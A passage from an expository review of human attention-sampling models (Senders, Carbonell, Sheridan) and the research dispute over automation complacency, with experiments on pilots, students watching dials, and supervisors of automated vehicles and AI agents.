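The same 33 students also watched the videos with their peripheral vision blocked. Eisma, Bakay and de Winter (2023), in *Expectancy or Salience?*, used a *gaze-contingent window*, a circular opening that follows the eyes across the screen. The opening was slightly larger than one dial, and everything outside it was plain grey. The table compares the two conditions. Its shares of time and look durations come from lines Bakay fitted to the data.

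| Measure | All dials visible | One dial visible |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of looks per second against bandwidth | 0.47 | 0.095 |
| Time on the fastest dial | 25% | 19% |
| Time on the slowest dial | 10% | 13% |
| Look duration, slowest dial (seconds) | 0.36 | 0.54 |
| Look duration, fastest dial (seconds) | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Crossings detected | 46.8% | 31.1% |
| Presses per second | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Presses per second that matched no crossing | 0.12 | 0.06 |

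With the window, the students divided their time almost equally, close to 17 percent per dial. Even the steepest slope for any student, 0.34, was below the average slope with all dials visible. A pointer's speed no longer affected whether they looked at it, as expected if they had previously noticed speed in their peripheral vision. They still spent more time on pointers near the line, though the effect was weaker. Eisma and colleagues suggest that a student who found a pointer close to its line tended to stay and watch it.

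The fall in detection came with fewer presses, but the presses were no less accurate. About 80 percent matched a crossing in the full view and 84 percent with the window. The students apparently judged the dial in front of them about as well as before, but were less often looking at the right dial when a crossing happened.

The window hid the dials' positions as well as their movement, so some of the loss may come from having to aim at a blank screen. The experiment also does not rule out that people can learn which dials are fast. Even with the window, they divided their time more unequally in the last fifteen seconds of a video than in the first fifteen, and detection rose from 29 to 34 percent over the seven videos. But each new video rearranged the dials, so what they had learned about a position soon became useless. Eisma and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with many hours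 of practice on one fixed arrangement.

### What people can use besides movement

Other experiments suggest that people can divide their looks sensibly without relying on differences in speed. In *Attention control in a demanding dynamic time-sharing environment*, Kulomäki, Oksama and colleagues (2021) gave 19 students four horizontal indicators whose pointers all moved at the same constant speed. The students had to reset each pointer when it reached a red bar. Some bars were closer to the start than others, so the indicators needed resetting at rates from 0.08 to 0.34 times a second. Students earned points for accurate resets and lost points for late ones.

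From the first trials, the students looked more often at the indicators that needed more resets. Another 18 students did the same almost immediately, even when the indicators changed places on every trial. But they could see where each bar was, so they could work out how soon each pointer would reach it. A supervisor has a similar advantage when a display shows the time until a vehicle reaches its next waypoint, but not when a fault can occur at any moment.

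The familiar bias also appeared in this task. The first group looked at the two slowest indicators more often than twice the rate of required resets, and at the fastest less often than twice that rate. Donk and Hagemeister (1994), in *Visual instrument monitoring as affected by simultaneous self-paced card sorting*, had examined several possible causes of this bias. Their results suggest that people tend to sample slow signals conditionally and fast ones periodically.

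The correlation formula may help explain the extra looks at slow dials. At the average revisit intervals in the 2018 data, the correlation between one reading and the next was about 0.9 on the slowest dial and close to zero on the fastest. A reading of the slow dial therefore still helps an observer decide when to return, whereas a reading of the fast dial is out of date before the next look. On this account, observers take the extra looks partly because they saw readings near the limit, and not only because they forget.

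### Separate screens and menus

A supervisor who has to open each vehicle's page from a menu, or whose screens are so far apart that some are out of view, is in much the same position as the students with the window. In the drone study by Porat and colleagues, for example, operators could at first open only one aircraft's health form at a time, so even fast changes on the closed forms could not draw their attention. The window experiment suggests that such supervisors will divide their looks too evenly among the channels, stay too long on each one and miss more events.

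Longer looks also reduce the number of channels a supervisor can watch. Averaged over the six dials, looks lasted about 0.41 seconds in the full view and 0.58 seconds with the window. By Senders's load equation, a person who could watch twelve dials with a bandwidth of 0.1 Hz in the full view could watch only eight with the window. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because the students had nothing else in view to draw them away and may have lingered by choice. But opening a page usually takes longer than moving the eyes, which would reduce the number further.

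The closest experimental parallel to a menu is an older study, *Sampling behavior in a four instrument monitoring task* (Bohnen, Leermakers and Venemans, 1996). It displayed four signals as numbers, and participants had to use a mouse each time they wanted to sample one. Bandwidth and the number of events on a signal had equally strong effects on how participants distributed their samples. Both mattered less when participants needed to watch a signal more closely because of a value they had just seen, such as one close to the event region. People can evidently learn where to look without a moving pointer to attract their attention, at least with four signals and only two different bandwidths. It is less clear that they could do so with a dozen vehicles whose behaviour changes during a mission.

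Designers can also try to replace the missing cues. Eisma and colleagues recommend making task-critical elements salient (noticeable enough to attract the eye), but this cannot help if the elements are on a hidden page. *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (2026), part of a line of recent work on this problem, examines visual and multimodal guidance for military mission commanders, some of whose displays may be completely out of view. Its theoretical argument for using other senses is that several visual messages compete for the same mental resources.

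An eye tracker could also help by identifying channels that the supervisor has neglected. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) assessed decision support of this general type, using an eye tracker in a simulated drone system. In 2018, Eisma and colleagues proposed temporarily making a signal more conspicuous when the situation is dangerous but its pointer hardly moves. That would address the weakness that Senders's stopped dial exposed, since supervisors have no reason to look back at a channel that has stopped changing.

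## Carbonell's queue of instruments, tested on pilots

An observer who has time to spare by Senders's load equation can still miss events, because two dials may need a look at the same moment. In their 1966 report, Senders and colleagues considered how often this happens. A dial needs a look when the observer is as uncertain about it as they are willing to be, so any delay raises the chance of missing an event there.

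### Simultaneous demand

In this theory, a channel "demands" a look when the observer becomes too uncertain about its state. *Simultaneous demand* occurs when one channel demands a look while the observer is still looking at another.

To calculate how often this happens, Senders and colleagues used two distributions. One, d(t), describes the time until another channel becomes due, and the other, o(t), describes how long looks last. If every look ends before the next channel becomes due, the observer can deal with each channel as well as if it were the only one. The more the two distributions overlap, the more often channels have to wait. The report gives the probability of simultaneous demand as

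∫ d(t) o(t) dt

This integral measures overlap, but it is not strictly a probability. If every look lasted 0.4 seconds and another channel always became due 0.1 seconds into it, the distributions would not overlap, yet every look would keep a channel waiting. Replacing o(t) with the chance that a look lasts longer than t gives the probability. With this correction, more channels and longer looks still make simultaneous demand more likely, because adding channels shortens the time until the next one becomes due, and longer looks leave more time for that to happen.

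Suppose each channel becomes due at random moments, once every five seconds on average. With *n* channels and looks of *D* seconds, the chance that at least one other channel becomes due during a look is

1 − e^(−0.2(n − 1)D)

With looks of 0.4 seconds, the chance that a look keeps another channel waiting is 8 percent for two channels, 33 percent for six and 59 percent for twelve. If looks last twice as long, the chance rises to 15 percent for two channels and 55 percent for six. By the load equation, six channels with 0.4-second looks take up only 48 percent of the observer's time, but one look in three keeps another channel waiting.

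In their 1969 report, Senders and colleagues set the probability of failure equal to the probability that two or more signals need attention at once. This is too pessimistic for most instruments, because a delayed reading does not always mean a missed event. A half-second delay in reading a fuel gauge, for example, seldom matters. Whether the observer misses an event depends on how long the channel waits and how long the event lasts, and the wait depends on which channel the observer chooses to read next.

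### The risk of not looking

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, deals with choices of this kind. It describes customers who arrive, a server who attends to them, and a rule for deciding who is next. Jaime Carbonell, who worked with Senders at the research company Bolt Beranek and Newman, applied it to the cockpit in 1966. He treated the pilot's eyes as the server and the instruments as the customers. An instrument rejoins the line as soon as the pilot has read it, so the number of customers never changes.

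Carbonell's rule for choosing the next instrument includes the cost of a mistake, which the dial experiments had left out. Senders and his co-authors had concluded in 1966 that laboratory subjects would behave like pilots only when the task included costs and gains. Carbonell learned from watching and talking to pilots of high-performance aircraft that this cost need not rise with the speed at which an instrument moves. An aircraft's roll can change quickly without much harm, while a fuel gauge hardly moves but an unexpected change in it can be extremely serious. The costs also depend on the manoeuvre, since during a landing the altimeter both moves quickly and matters a great deal.

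In the model, each instrument *i* has a cost Cᵢ, incurred if its reading goes beyond a limit, and a probability Pᵢ that this has happened since the pilot last saw it. The total risk of not looking at any instrument is

R = Σ Cᵢ Pᵢ / (1 − Pᵢ)

Looking at an instrument removes its term from the sum, because the pilot then knows its reading. The pilot looks at the instrument with the largest term so that the remaining risk is as small as possible.

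Suppose that a pilot on approach has not looked at three instruments for a while:

| Instrument | Cost C | Probability P | P / (1 − P) | Risk term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter | 10 | 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.53 |
| Airspeed indicator | 3 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Heading indicator | 1 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The pilot looks first at the heading indicator, although an error there is least serious. If the heading is correct, its term falls almost to zero, and the pilot looks next at the airspeed indicator unless the altimeter's probability has risen sharply in the meantime. The altimeter would have come first only if its probability had been above 13 percent.

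The result depends on the unusual form of the risk term. An ordinary expected cost, C times P, would be 0.5 for the altimeter and 0.6 for both airspeed and heading, leaving the pilot undecided between those two. Dividing by 1 − P makes the term grow without limit as the probability approaches 1. Carbonell wanted this effect because it forces the pilot to look eventually at every instrument that is probably out of limits, however small its C. But it also means that a trivial instrument that is almost certainly out of limits can take precedence over a vital one that is probably, but not certainly, within them.

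### How the probability grows after a look

When the pilot looks at an instrument, he or she knows the reading exactly. For each later moment, the model needs the most likely value and the spread around it.

In Senders's conditional sampling model, the best guess of a pointer's position drifts back to its average with time. Carbonell thought this wrong for a high-performance aircraft, which does not return to its intended height or heading by itself. If the pilot does nothing, the most likely value therefore stays at the last reading, Y₀. If the pilot makes a correction, it moves towards the desired value, and its distance from that value t seconds after the look is

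Y₀ e^(−Kt)

where K is larger for a faster correction.

The spread grows whether or not the pilot makes a correction, because air currents and other random influences continue to act on the aircraft. Its square, the variance, is

σ₀² (1 − ρ² + Ht)

σ₀ is the standard deviation of the random fluctuations, and ρ is the correlation between the present reading and the last one, as in Senders's model. H, which Carbonell called the divergence constant, represents both the pilot's forgetting and the fear of a sustained drift. It keeps the variance rising after the correlation has faded. Pᵢ is the share of a bell curve with this centre and spread that lies outside the limits. It approaches 1 if the pilot waits long enough.

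For example, an altimeter might have limits 100 feet above and below the desired height and a last reading 50 feet too high, with σ₀ = 60 feet, ρ falling as e^(−0.2t), and H = 0.05 per second. After two seconds, the probability that the aircraft is outside the limits is 15 percent if the pilot has done nothing and 5 percent if the pilot is making a correction with K = 0.5. After ten seconds, the probabilities are 27 and 17 percent. A correction therefore gives the pilot more time to look elsewhere, but the extra time shrinks as forgetting and drift build up.

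The calculation gives the probability that the reading is outside its limits now. A reading that goes out of limits and comes back before the next look adds nothing to the risk, although a supervisor might count it as a missed event. The model suits a pilot who has to correct lasting deviations better than a monitor who has to report every brief one.

Carbonell looked for a mathematical solution, but the priorities depended in a complicated way on the last readings, the time since each look and the costs, so he simulated the model on a computer. With large divergence constants, the simulated pilot checked the instruments at nearly regular intervals. When the last readings counted for more, the intervals became irregular, as observers had found them to be in real flights under stress.

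### Three pilots approach Boston

In the 1969 study, Senders and colleagues tested Carbonell's model and the bandwidth model on pilots in a Link trainer, a ground-based cockpit simulator that the researchers had adjusted to fly more like a modern fighter. The pilots, Dante Memmolo, Philip McNamara and James Fisher of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, were in their early forties and had 5,200 to 7,000 hours of flying experience. After five hours of practice, they flew a simulated instrument approach to Logan Airport in Boston, which they already knew. The approach took about nine minutes and had three phases: level flight and the start of the descent, a full turn, and the final approach.

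A computer recorded the instrument readings and the pilots' control movements ten times a second. Electrodes on the skin around the eyes picked up small voltages that changed as the eyes turned. The pilots said the wires bothered them less than an oxygen mask and helmet. The electrodes showed horizontal eye movements clearly, but the vertical signal drifted, and blinking and talking disturbed it. The people reading the records often had to infer from the sequence of movements which row of instruments a pilot was looking at, so the counts of looks contain some error.

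To apply the bandwidth model, the researchers had to decide which pointer movements required attention. An altimeter reading is supposed to fall during a descent, and only departures from the intended descent matter. They therefore estimated the course that the pilot meant to fly, subtracted it from the readings and measured the bandwidth of the remainder. Then they compared each instrument's share of the total bandwidth with its share of the pilot's looking time. The table shows the correlations, with ranges that cover several flights by each pilot and calculations with and without certain instruments.

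| Pilot | Level flight and descent | Turn | Final approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memmolo | 0.83 to 0.93 | 0.64 to 0.79 | – |
| McNamara | 0.11 to 0.26 | 0.74 to 0.95 | 0.60 to 0.69 |
| Fisher | – | 0.63 to 0.95 | −0.49 to −0.15 |

The higher figures for the turn depend on leaving out the rate-of-turn indicator and the engine speed gauge. Both pointers moved a good deal, but the pilots seldom looked at them. A pilot can learn about a turn from other instruments, and the bandwidth model does not account for this.

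### Why flying defeats the bandwidth model

On the final approach, Fisher tended to look less at the instruments whose readings had higher bandwidths. Under the model, he would spend about 1 percent of his looking time on the indicators that show whether the aircraft is on the radio beam to the runway, and 26 percent on the engine speed gauge. In one flight he spent 23 percent on the beam indicators and 3 percent on engine speed.

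The students in Senders's experiments could not affect the dials, but a pilot's corrections keep the needles of the beam indicators almost still. The signal left on the dial is only the error that the pilot could not or would not remove. Its bandwidth can be low because the pilot is giving it so much attention, so an analyst who relies on that signal will underestimate how often the pilot needs to look. The pilot has to guard against the movement that would occur without the corrections. Senders and colleagues wrote that a pilot's looks depend on "possibility" rather than "actuality."

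They inferred that Fisher was controlling the aircraft more tightly than the others, but they based this largely on the correlations they were trying to explain and had no separate measure of how tightly each pilot flew. Tight control also does not readily explain McNamara's low correlations in level flight, where a pilot should be closer to a monitor. During level flight, he looked at the altimeter far less than the model predicted, and at the airspeed indicator and compass far more.

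### Results of the queueing model

Carbonell's model needed five constants for each signal. The researchers took the bandwidth and variance from the recorded readings. For the limit, the cost and the divergence constant, they relied mainly on a questionnaire that the pilots filled in after the flights. The pilots gave the smallest deviation they could detect on each instrument, the deviation they would like to stay within and the deviation that would call for emergency action. They also said how important each instrument was in each phase. To estimate the divergence constant, the researchers had the pilots draw curves showing how their concern would grow, from calm to total panic, if an instrument stopped working.

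The simulated pilot then chose an instrument every 0.4 seconds and read its value from the recording of the real flight. Each run had 240 looks, or 96 seconds of flying. The researchers ran seven cases, covering all three phases for McNamara and two for each of the others. The table shows Memmolo's looks during the turn.

| Instrument | Memmolo's looks | Simulated looks |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch and roll | 41.9% | 43.8% |
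| Altimeter | 25.4% | 20.4% |
| Heading | 25.0% | 27.9% |
| Airspeed | 7.0% | 7.9% |
| Rate of climb | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The average error here is 2.3 percentage points per instrument, and it ranged from 1.0 to 3.6 across the seven cases. The next table gives each of the two models' correlation with where the pilots actually looked, in level flight and in the turn.

| Pilot and phase | Bandwidth model | Queueing model |
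|---|---|---|
| Memmolo, level flight and descent | 0.905 | 0.966 |
| Memmolo, turn | 0.730 | 0.974 |
| McNamara, level flight and descent | 0.190 | 0.994 |
| McNamara, turn | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| Fisher, turn | 0.903 | 0.984 |

The queueing model did better every time, by the widest margin for McNamara in level flight, where the bandwidth model had almost failed. The queueing model was least accurate on the final approach, with an average error of about 3.3 percentage points, but even there it matched Fisher's looks much more closely than the bandwidth model did.

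The simulation's errors were largest for rate of climb, airspeed and altitude. These readings are closely related, since an aircraft that begins to climb soon changes altitude and often airspeed. A pilot can use one to judge another, but in the simulation each instrument's risk grew independently of the others.

### How much the close fit proves

The comparison favours the queueing model because only that model used the pilots' stated priorities. The researchers also adjusted it after seeing how well it fitted. In early runs, its errors were related to how steeply each signal's strength fell off at high frequencies, so they changed how they calculated bandwidth. They also multiplied all the divergence constants by various factors and tried different limits between the deviations the pilots had named.

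The researchers chose some costs in the same way. McNamara had erased his original costs for the final approach and written new ones over them. The new costs gave distorted results, so the researchers used the old ones, which they could still read. Memmolo had first marked the rate-of-climb indicator as not applicable in one phase and later gave it a cost. He hardly ever looked at it, and a cost of zero fitted best. Senders and colleagues suggested that thinking too much about a habitual skill may make a pilot's answers less accurate. That is plausible, but if researchers use the eye movements to decide which answers to believe, the answers no longer predict those movements independently.

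In level flight and in the turn, the simulation used six signals, counting pitch and roll separately, and therefore thirty constants. It produced five percentages that had to add up to 100. The researchers could not freely choose most of the constants, but with so few percentages to match, a few well-chosen adjustments can produce a correlation above 0.95. A stricter test would have set the constants using data from one flight and predicted another, or set them using data from two pilots and predicted the third.

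The test also did not check the most distinctive part of Carbonell's model, which is that it predicts at every moment which instrument the pilot will look at next. It does this from the last readings and the time since each look. The researchers compared only the total looks at each instrument over a minute and a half. A much simpler rule, which divided looks according to the importance that the pilots gave each instrument, might have matched those totals almost as well, but the study did not try one. Senders and colleagues proposed comparing short sequences of simulated and real looks as a next step.

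Carbonell and his colleagues thought it premature to design instrument panels with the queueing model, since it still needed tuning to particular pilots and phases of flight. They recommended the bandwidth model, despite its weaker predictions, for entirely new systems, which have no experienced pilots to question. The study gives good reason to think that costs and control actions affect where pilots look, but much weaker evidence for the exact formula.

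### From pilots to supervisors

Automation removes the difficulty that made the bandwidth model fail on Fisher's approach, because the person's looks no longer keep the needles still. Senders and colleagues thought a person might then watch the instruments in one of two ways. The person might keep looking as often as when flying, so that automation would reduce the manual work but not the visual work, or might look only as often as the displayed signals required. The researchers expected the second, but had no data from an automatic system to test it.

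Senders and Posner (1976) applied the queueing approach to industrial plants in *A Queueing Model of Monitoring and Supervisory Behaviour*. They considered people who, because of automation, supervised a continuous process instead of controlling it directly, and had many displays to watch. Some displays show only present values. Others also show recent values, or much older records that let the supervisor judge whether a present value is unusual.

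Senders and Posner cite earlier work by Posner and Bernholtz on closed queueing networks, in which a fixed number of units circulate and may spend time away before rejoining the queue. The displays in a control room can be treated as such units, since each needs no attention for a while after a check, then becomes due and waits for the supervisor. Suppose a check takes 10 seconds and a display is then safe to leave for 110 seconds. Twelve displays fill the supervisor's time exactly, if none becomes due while the supervisor is checking another. With eighteen, the average time between checks of the same display is at least three minutes, and each further display adds at least 10 seconds. A display that records the recent past would still let the supervisor discover an event that began and ended during the wait, though perhaps too late to act.

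## Sheridan's optimal sampling interval and the dispute over complacency

In *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, Sheridan (1970) asked how long a supervisor should wait between looks at a display. A control-room supervisor with only two or three displays can look at one again at once or leave it alone for an hour. A supervisor with too many displays cannot choose the interval, because there is always another to check. Carbonell's model also left out this choice, since its simulated pilot read some instrument every 0.4 seconds and decided only which one.

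How often to look matters only if looking has a drawback, such as taking time from other work. Otherwise, the supervisor would watch constantly. Waiting has a drawback too, because a reading becomes less useful as the process changes. Sheridan's supervisor resets the controls at each look, using the best information available, and aims for the greatest value over time.

### What a look is worth before anyone takes it

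Sheridan used Bayesian preposterior analysis, a method for calculating what a piece of information will be worth on average before anyone has seen it. It starts from the supervisor's existing beliefs about the process, expressed as probabilities.

As an illustration, suppose that an automated truck drives on a mine road that is clear 80 percent of the time and obstructed the rest. The supervisor can set the truck to drive fast or slowly, with these payoffs in points per minute:

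| Setting | Road clear | Road obstructed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | −20 |
| Slow | 6 | 4 |

The supervisor first works out which speed is best if they don't look. Driving fast is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points a minute on average, and driving slowly is worth 5.6, so the truck should go slowly.

Next, the supervisor considers what a look could show. If the road is clear, the best setting is fast, for 10 points a minute. If it is obstructed, the best setting is slow, for 4. Weighted by their probabilities, these average 8.8 points a minute. A fresh look is therefore worth 3.2 points a minute, and the supervisor can work this out before looking.

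The reading becomes less reliable with time. Suppose that ten minutes after a look, a road that was clear has a 95 percent chance of still being clear, and one that was obstructed has an 80 percent chance of still being obstructed. The same arithmetic gives an average of 7.68 points, so the advantage has shrunk to 2.08. If the probabilities continue to drift in this way, after about 43 minutes the chance that a clear road is still clear has fallen to 86 percent, and driving slowly becomes the better choice whatever the look showed. The old reading still carries a little information, but it has no value because it no longer changes the setting.

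Finally, the supervisor adds up the advantage over the whole interval, subtracts the penalty for the look, and divides by the length of the interval. The best interval gives the highest result. If the penalty is 5.3 points, the best interval is ten minutes.

### A formula for the interval

A simpler case, again only an illustration, gives the interval directly. Suppose that a reading drifts at random after each look, so that the variance of the supervisor's error grows as s²t, where t is the time since the look. The process loses k times the squared error every second, and each look costs c in the same units. The expected loss at time t is then ks²t per second. Over an interval of T seconds it adds up to ks²T²/2. Adding the cost of one look and dividing by T gives the average cost per second:

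ks²T/2 + c/T

The first term rises with longer intervals and the second falls. Their sum is smallest when

T = √(2c / (ks²))

With c = 2 and ks² = 0.01, the best interval is 20 seconds and the average cost is 0.2 per second. The cost changes slowly around this point. Looking every 10 seconds or every 40 seconds raises it to 0.25 per second, only a quarter more than the minimum.

Because of the square root, a channel should get twice as many looks only if its ks² is four times as large. Senders's periodic sampling model requires sixteen times as many looks at the fastest of his six dials as at the slowest. If ks² rises in proportion to bandwidth, the square-root rule requires only four times as many. His students made 3.7 times as many, after the correction for repeated looks. The agreement may be accidental, since the dials did not drift in quite this way and the students incurred no penalty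 for looking, but it suggests that looking at slow channels more often than the Nyquist rate is not necessarily a mistake.

The formula assumes that the supervisor has time for every look. If a look takes 2 seconds, ten of the channels in the example take up all of the supervisor's time. With more than ten, the shortest possible interval is 2 seconds times the number of channels, and the cost of a look no longer affects it.

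| Channels | Revisit interval (seconds) | Loss per channel from old readings | Total loss from old readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.10 per second | 0.5 per second |
| 10 | 20 | 0.10 per second | 1.0 per second |
| 15 | 30 | 0.15 per second | 2.25 per second |
| 20 | 40 | 0.20 per second | 4.0 per second |
| 30 | 60 | 0.30 per second | 9.0 per second |

Going from ten channels to twenty doubles the loss on each channel and quadruples the total.

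Remote operators of automated vehicles show a similar pattern when several vehicles need help at road works. *Introducing ROADS* (2025) found that operators neglected requests for the shortest time when they had one request and for the longest time, on average, when they had four at once. Missed requests followed a similar trend. Operators also differed most from one another with four requests, so average capacity would be a poor guide to what a particular person can manage. But these vehicles had already requested help. A supervisor who also had to discover the problem would presumably take longer.

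Engineers who schedule machinery inspections face much the same trade-off, between the labour of inspecting early and the repairs and lost production that follow when a fault is found late. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) applies this trade-off to people who confirm the work of AI agents on multi-step tasks. For these users, the drawbacks of checking include the annoyance of being interrupted, and the consequences of an error include the effort of recovering from it. The two are hard to express in the same units, which complicates any use of Sheridan's method outside a laboratory.

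### People avoid long intervals

Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, compared people's performance with the optimum. Participants predicted a randomly varying signal and chose when to sample it. Their score combined a penalty for sampling with the average squared difference between the signal and their control setting, so the researchers could calculate the best strategy exactly.

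Sheridan and Rouse's participants departed from the optimal sampling interval in several consistent ways. In particular, they tended to avoid long intervals even when these were best, although each sample carried a penalty. Senders's students had also returned too soon to their slow dials, but they faced no penalty for looking.

The researchers also calculated what signal properties would have made each person's behaviour closest to optimal. In the example above, someone who looks every 10 seconds instead of every 20 behaves as if ks² were four times its true value. That person may think the signal drifts faster than it does, but the same behaviour would be right for someone who minded errors four times as much, or minded looking only a quarter as much. The intervals alone don't show which explanation is correct. Sheridan and Rouse at least knew the true costs, because they had set them.

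### Missed failures of reliable automation

Aviation psychologists feared the opposite, that pilots would check automatic equipment too seldom because it had worked well so far. They called this *complacency*.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported what they described as the first empirical evidence of how such complacency affects performance. In two experiments, forty people each completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. Their main task was to do manual tracking, which needs constant small corrections, and manage the aircraft's fuel. Meanwhile, an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and the participants were supposed to catch any it missed.

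The researchers varied the routine's reliability, the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability participants detected substantially fewer of the routine's failures than the variable-reliability participants.

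The number of failures does not readily explain this difference. The variable routine's average reliability lay between the two constant levels, so people who responded only to the average failure rate should have done about as well with it as the constant groups did on average. Participants seem to have watched more closely when the routine's performance kept changing. That could reflect suspicion, but it could also be good sampling, because a supervisor learns more from a look when the routine's reliability may have dropped since the last one.

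The researchers also had people monitor the system with no other task. These participants detected failures very efficiently, regardless of the routine's reliability. The failures were evidently easy to see for someone who was looking. The busy participants lacked the time to check the display, or the willingness to spend time on it when it seldom required action.

May and colleagues, also in 1993, found that people detected more failures when automation was less reliable, as a sampling model would predict. But even with unreliable automation, they did worse than people who monitored without automation. Automation that catches some malfunctions leaves fewer for the person to find, so it would make sense to look somewhat less often, but detection rates cannot show whether people looked too little.

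### The best observer also misses failures

In 2000, Neville Moray and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed failure is not evidence of complacency, because even the best possible schedule of looks has gaps in which a short failure can begin and end. To show complacency, researchers would have to work out how often an ideal observer would look and then show that the person looked less often.

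Suppose that a failure lasts 10 seconds and does 100 units of harm unless the supervisor sees it before it ends. A look catches any failure that began in the previous 10 seconds. If failures occur every 250 seconds on average, a look has about a 4 percent chance of catching one and so prevents 4 units of harm on average. If each look carries a penalty of 2 units, the supervisor should look every 10 seconds and will catch every failure. But if failures occur only every 1,000 seconds on average, a look prevents just 1 unit of harm, which is less than the penalty. The best policy is then never to look, so an ideal supervisor would detect no failures.

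If the harm is instead set at 1,000 units per failure, the supervisor in the second case should again look every 10 seconds. Whether someone looks too seldom therefore depends partly on how much harm a failure is judged to do, and a company may judge that differently from its operator.

Moray and Inagaki also objected to blaming operators. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their warning that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design." The article also reports that when the British Rail Accident Investigation Branch classified accidents to track workers since 2005, the most common factor was "complacency and over familiarity," which it assigned to 75 percent of them. In a 2015 near miss near Doncaster, a team had walked back along the line without incident while trains were running, and assumed that they could do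 the same after lunch. All of them agreed that complacency had played a part. A Bayesian would also lower their estimate of the risk after an uneventful walk, though one safe walk is very little evidence.

The safety specialist Gemma Innes-Jones, whose work the article discusses, would ask of such cases whether people failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and accepted it. The same distinction applies in a sampling model, where a supervisor may look too seldom because they underestimate how often failures occur or because they give too little weight to the harm. Better information about failures would help in the first case but might not in the second.

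Psychologists who still use the term have partly accepted the objection. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, define complacency as "sub-optimal monitoring of automation performance." By that definition, researchers must specify optimal monitoring before they can identify complacency, but they have often inferred complacency from a missed failure or a slow response.

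### Comparing looks with the optimum

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to supply the missing optimum. They modelled a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention among the tasks. They then applied the model to data from an earlier experiment.

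In their model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, even though rarer failures might seem to call for fewer looks. The calculation above suggests how this can happen. As long as a look is worthwhile, the best interval equals the length of a failure, and making failures somewhat rarer does not change it. If that holds, a person who looks less at more reliable automation is making a mistake.

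Participants with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor less efficiently than the others, which supports the original finding. But their monitoring became more efficient over time. Bagheri and Jamieson considered this inconsistent with complacency, since if good experience had made these participants complacent, more of it should have made their monitoring worse. They may instead have started with a poor strategy and gradually improved it.

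That reading of the trend is reasonable, but it does not make the participants' strategy optimal, and it depends on the costs in the model. If researchers could adjust these costs to fit how often participants looked, as Carbonell's colleagues did with some of theirs, the test could not show whether participants were complacent, because almost any rate of looking is optimal for some set of costs. A convincing test would fix the costs beforehand, tell participants what they are and pay them accordingly, as Sheridan and Rouse's scoring rule came close to doing.

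### What eye trackers have added

In *Near-Perfect Automation*, Sibley, Devlin and colleagues (2021) studied automation that almost never failed. Seventy-three people supervised three search feeds for 40 minutes. The automation made only two mistakes, missing one target and raising one false alarm. Sixty-seven percent of participants identified the false alarm, but only 34 percent identified the miss. Unlike a false alarm, which gives a supervisor something to check, a miss may leave nothing on the display to suggest a problem.

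Participants who detected the failures looked at the centre sensor feed longer and more often. Those who detected the false alarm also had a more complex scan pattern in the two minutes around it. The researchers compared participants only with one another, not with an ideal observer, so the results don't show whether the 66 percent who failed to identify the miss had looked too rarely. An ideal observer with other work to do might also have missed a single such mistake in 40 minutes.

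Competition between tasks also changes the order in which people look at the areas of a display. In *Gaze transition entropy as a measure of attention allocation*, Cui, Sato and colleagues (2024) had people do a tracking task, a system-monitoring task and a communication task at the same time, and measured the randomness of their eye movements in two ways. *Stationary gaze entropy* is higher when a person divides looks more evenly among the areas. For three areas, it is 1.58 bits if each gets a third of the looks, and 0.92 bits if one gets 80 percent and the others 10 percent each. *Gaze transition entropy* measures how hard it is to predict the next area from the current one. A person who always checks three areas in the same order has a stationary entropy of 1.58 bits but a transition entropy of zero.

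Both measures fell when the tracking task required more continuous monitoring. People evidently organised their looks around the tracking task, which could not wait. This fits what Parasuraman and colleagues found, that people missed failures only when they had other tasks, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that participants had simply stopped paying attention.

Average looking time can hide changes in the length of individual looks, which matter most to a sampling model. In the first study of *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026), drivers used partial automation on five drives, the last of which ended in a system failure. They looked away from the road about 20 percent of the time throughout, but their individual looks away tended to get longer over the first four drives. On the fifth drive, these looks were shorter again, similar to those on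 the second.

A driver who looks away from the road for 12 seconds in every minute could take twelve looks of one second or three looks of four seconds. If the variance of the driver's error grows steadily while the eyes are off the road, as in the illustration above, the longer looks cause four times the loss. Complacency in Moray and Inagaki's sense could therefore develop even if the total share of time spent looking at the road stays the same. The looks were shorter on the fifth drive, so the trend may not continue indefinitely.

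More looks do not always mean better monitoring either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tracked the eyes of people who oversaw AI agents and sometimes had to find defects that gave no warning. Across all participants, success was associated with fewer fixations a minute. But the sixteen people who resolved one such defect and missed another made about seven more fixations a minute on the task in which they succeeded. Differences between people may therefore not show what helps an individual. After the researchers adjusted for task length and order, the relation within individuals was still positive but too uncertain to rely on.

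Time spent without typing differed more clearly. Participants spent 62 percent of the time not typing when they resolved a silent defect, and 43 percent when they missed one. They may have been reading or thinking, in which case the length of each check mattered at least as much as the number of checks.

Sheridan's method counts every look as a reading, but tired or bored people can look at a display without taking it in. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) treats disengaging from a task and becoming less vigilant as separate conditions, with different patterns of eye movement. A supervisor in either condition might look as often as the optimum requires and still miss a visible failure, and counting looks would not reveal the problem.

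### Vehicles that rarely fail

A vehicle that works normally until something breaks needs a slightly different calculation. Suppose that silent faults occur at an average rate of λ per second, and that each does h units of harm for every second it goes unnoticed. If the supervisor looks every T seconds, a fault waits T/2 seconds on average. The average cost per second is λhT/2 + c/T, and the best interval is

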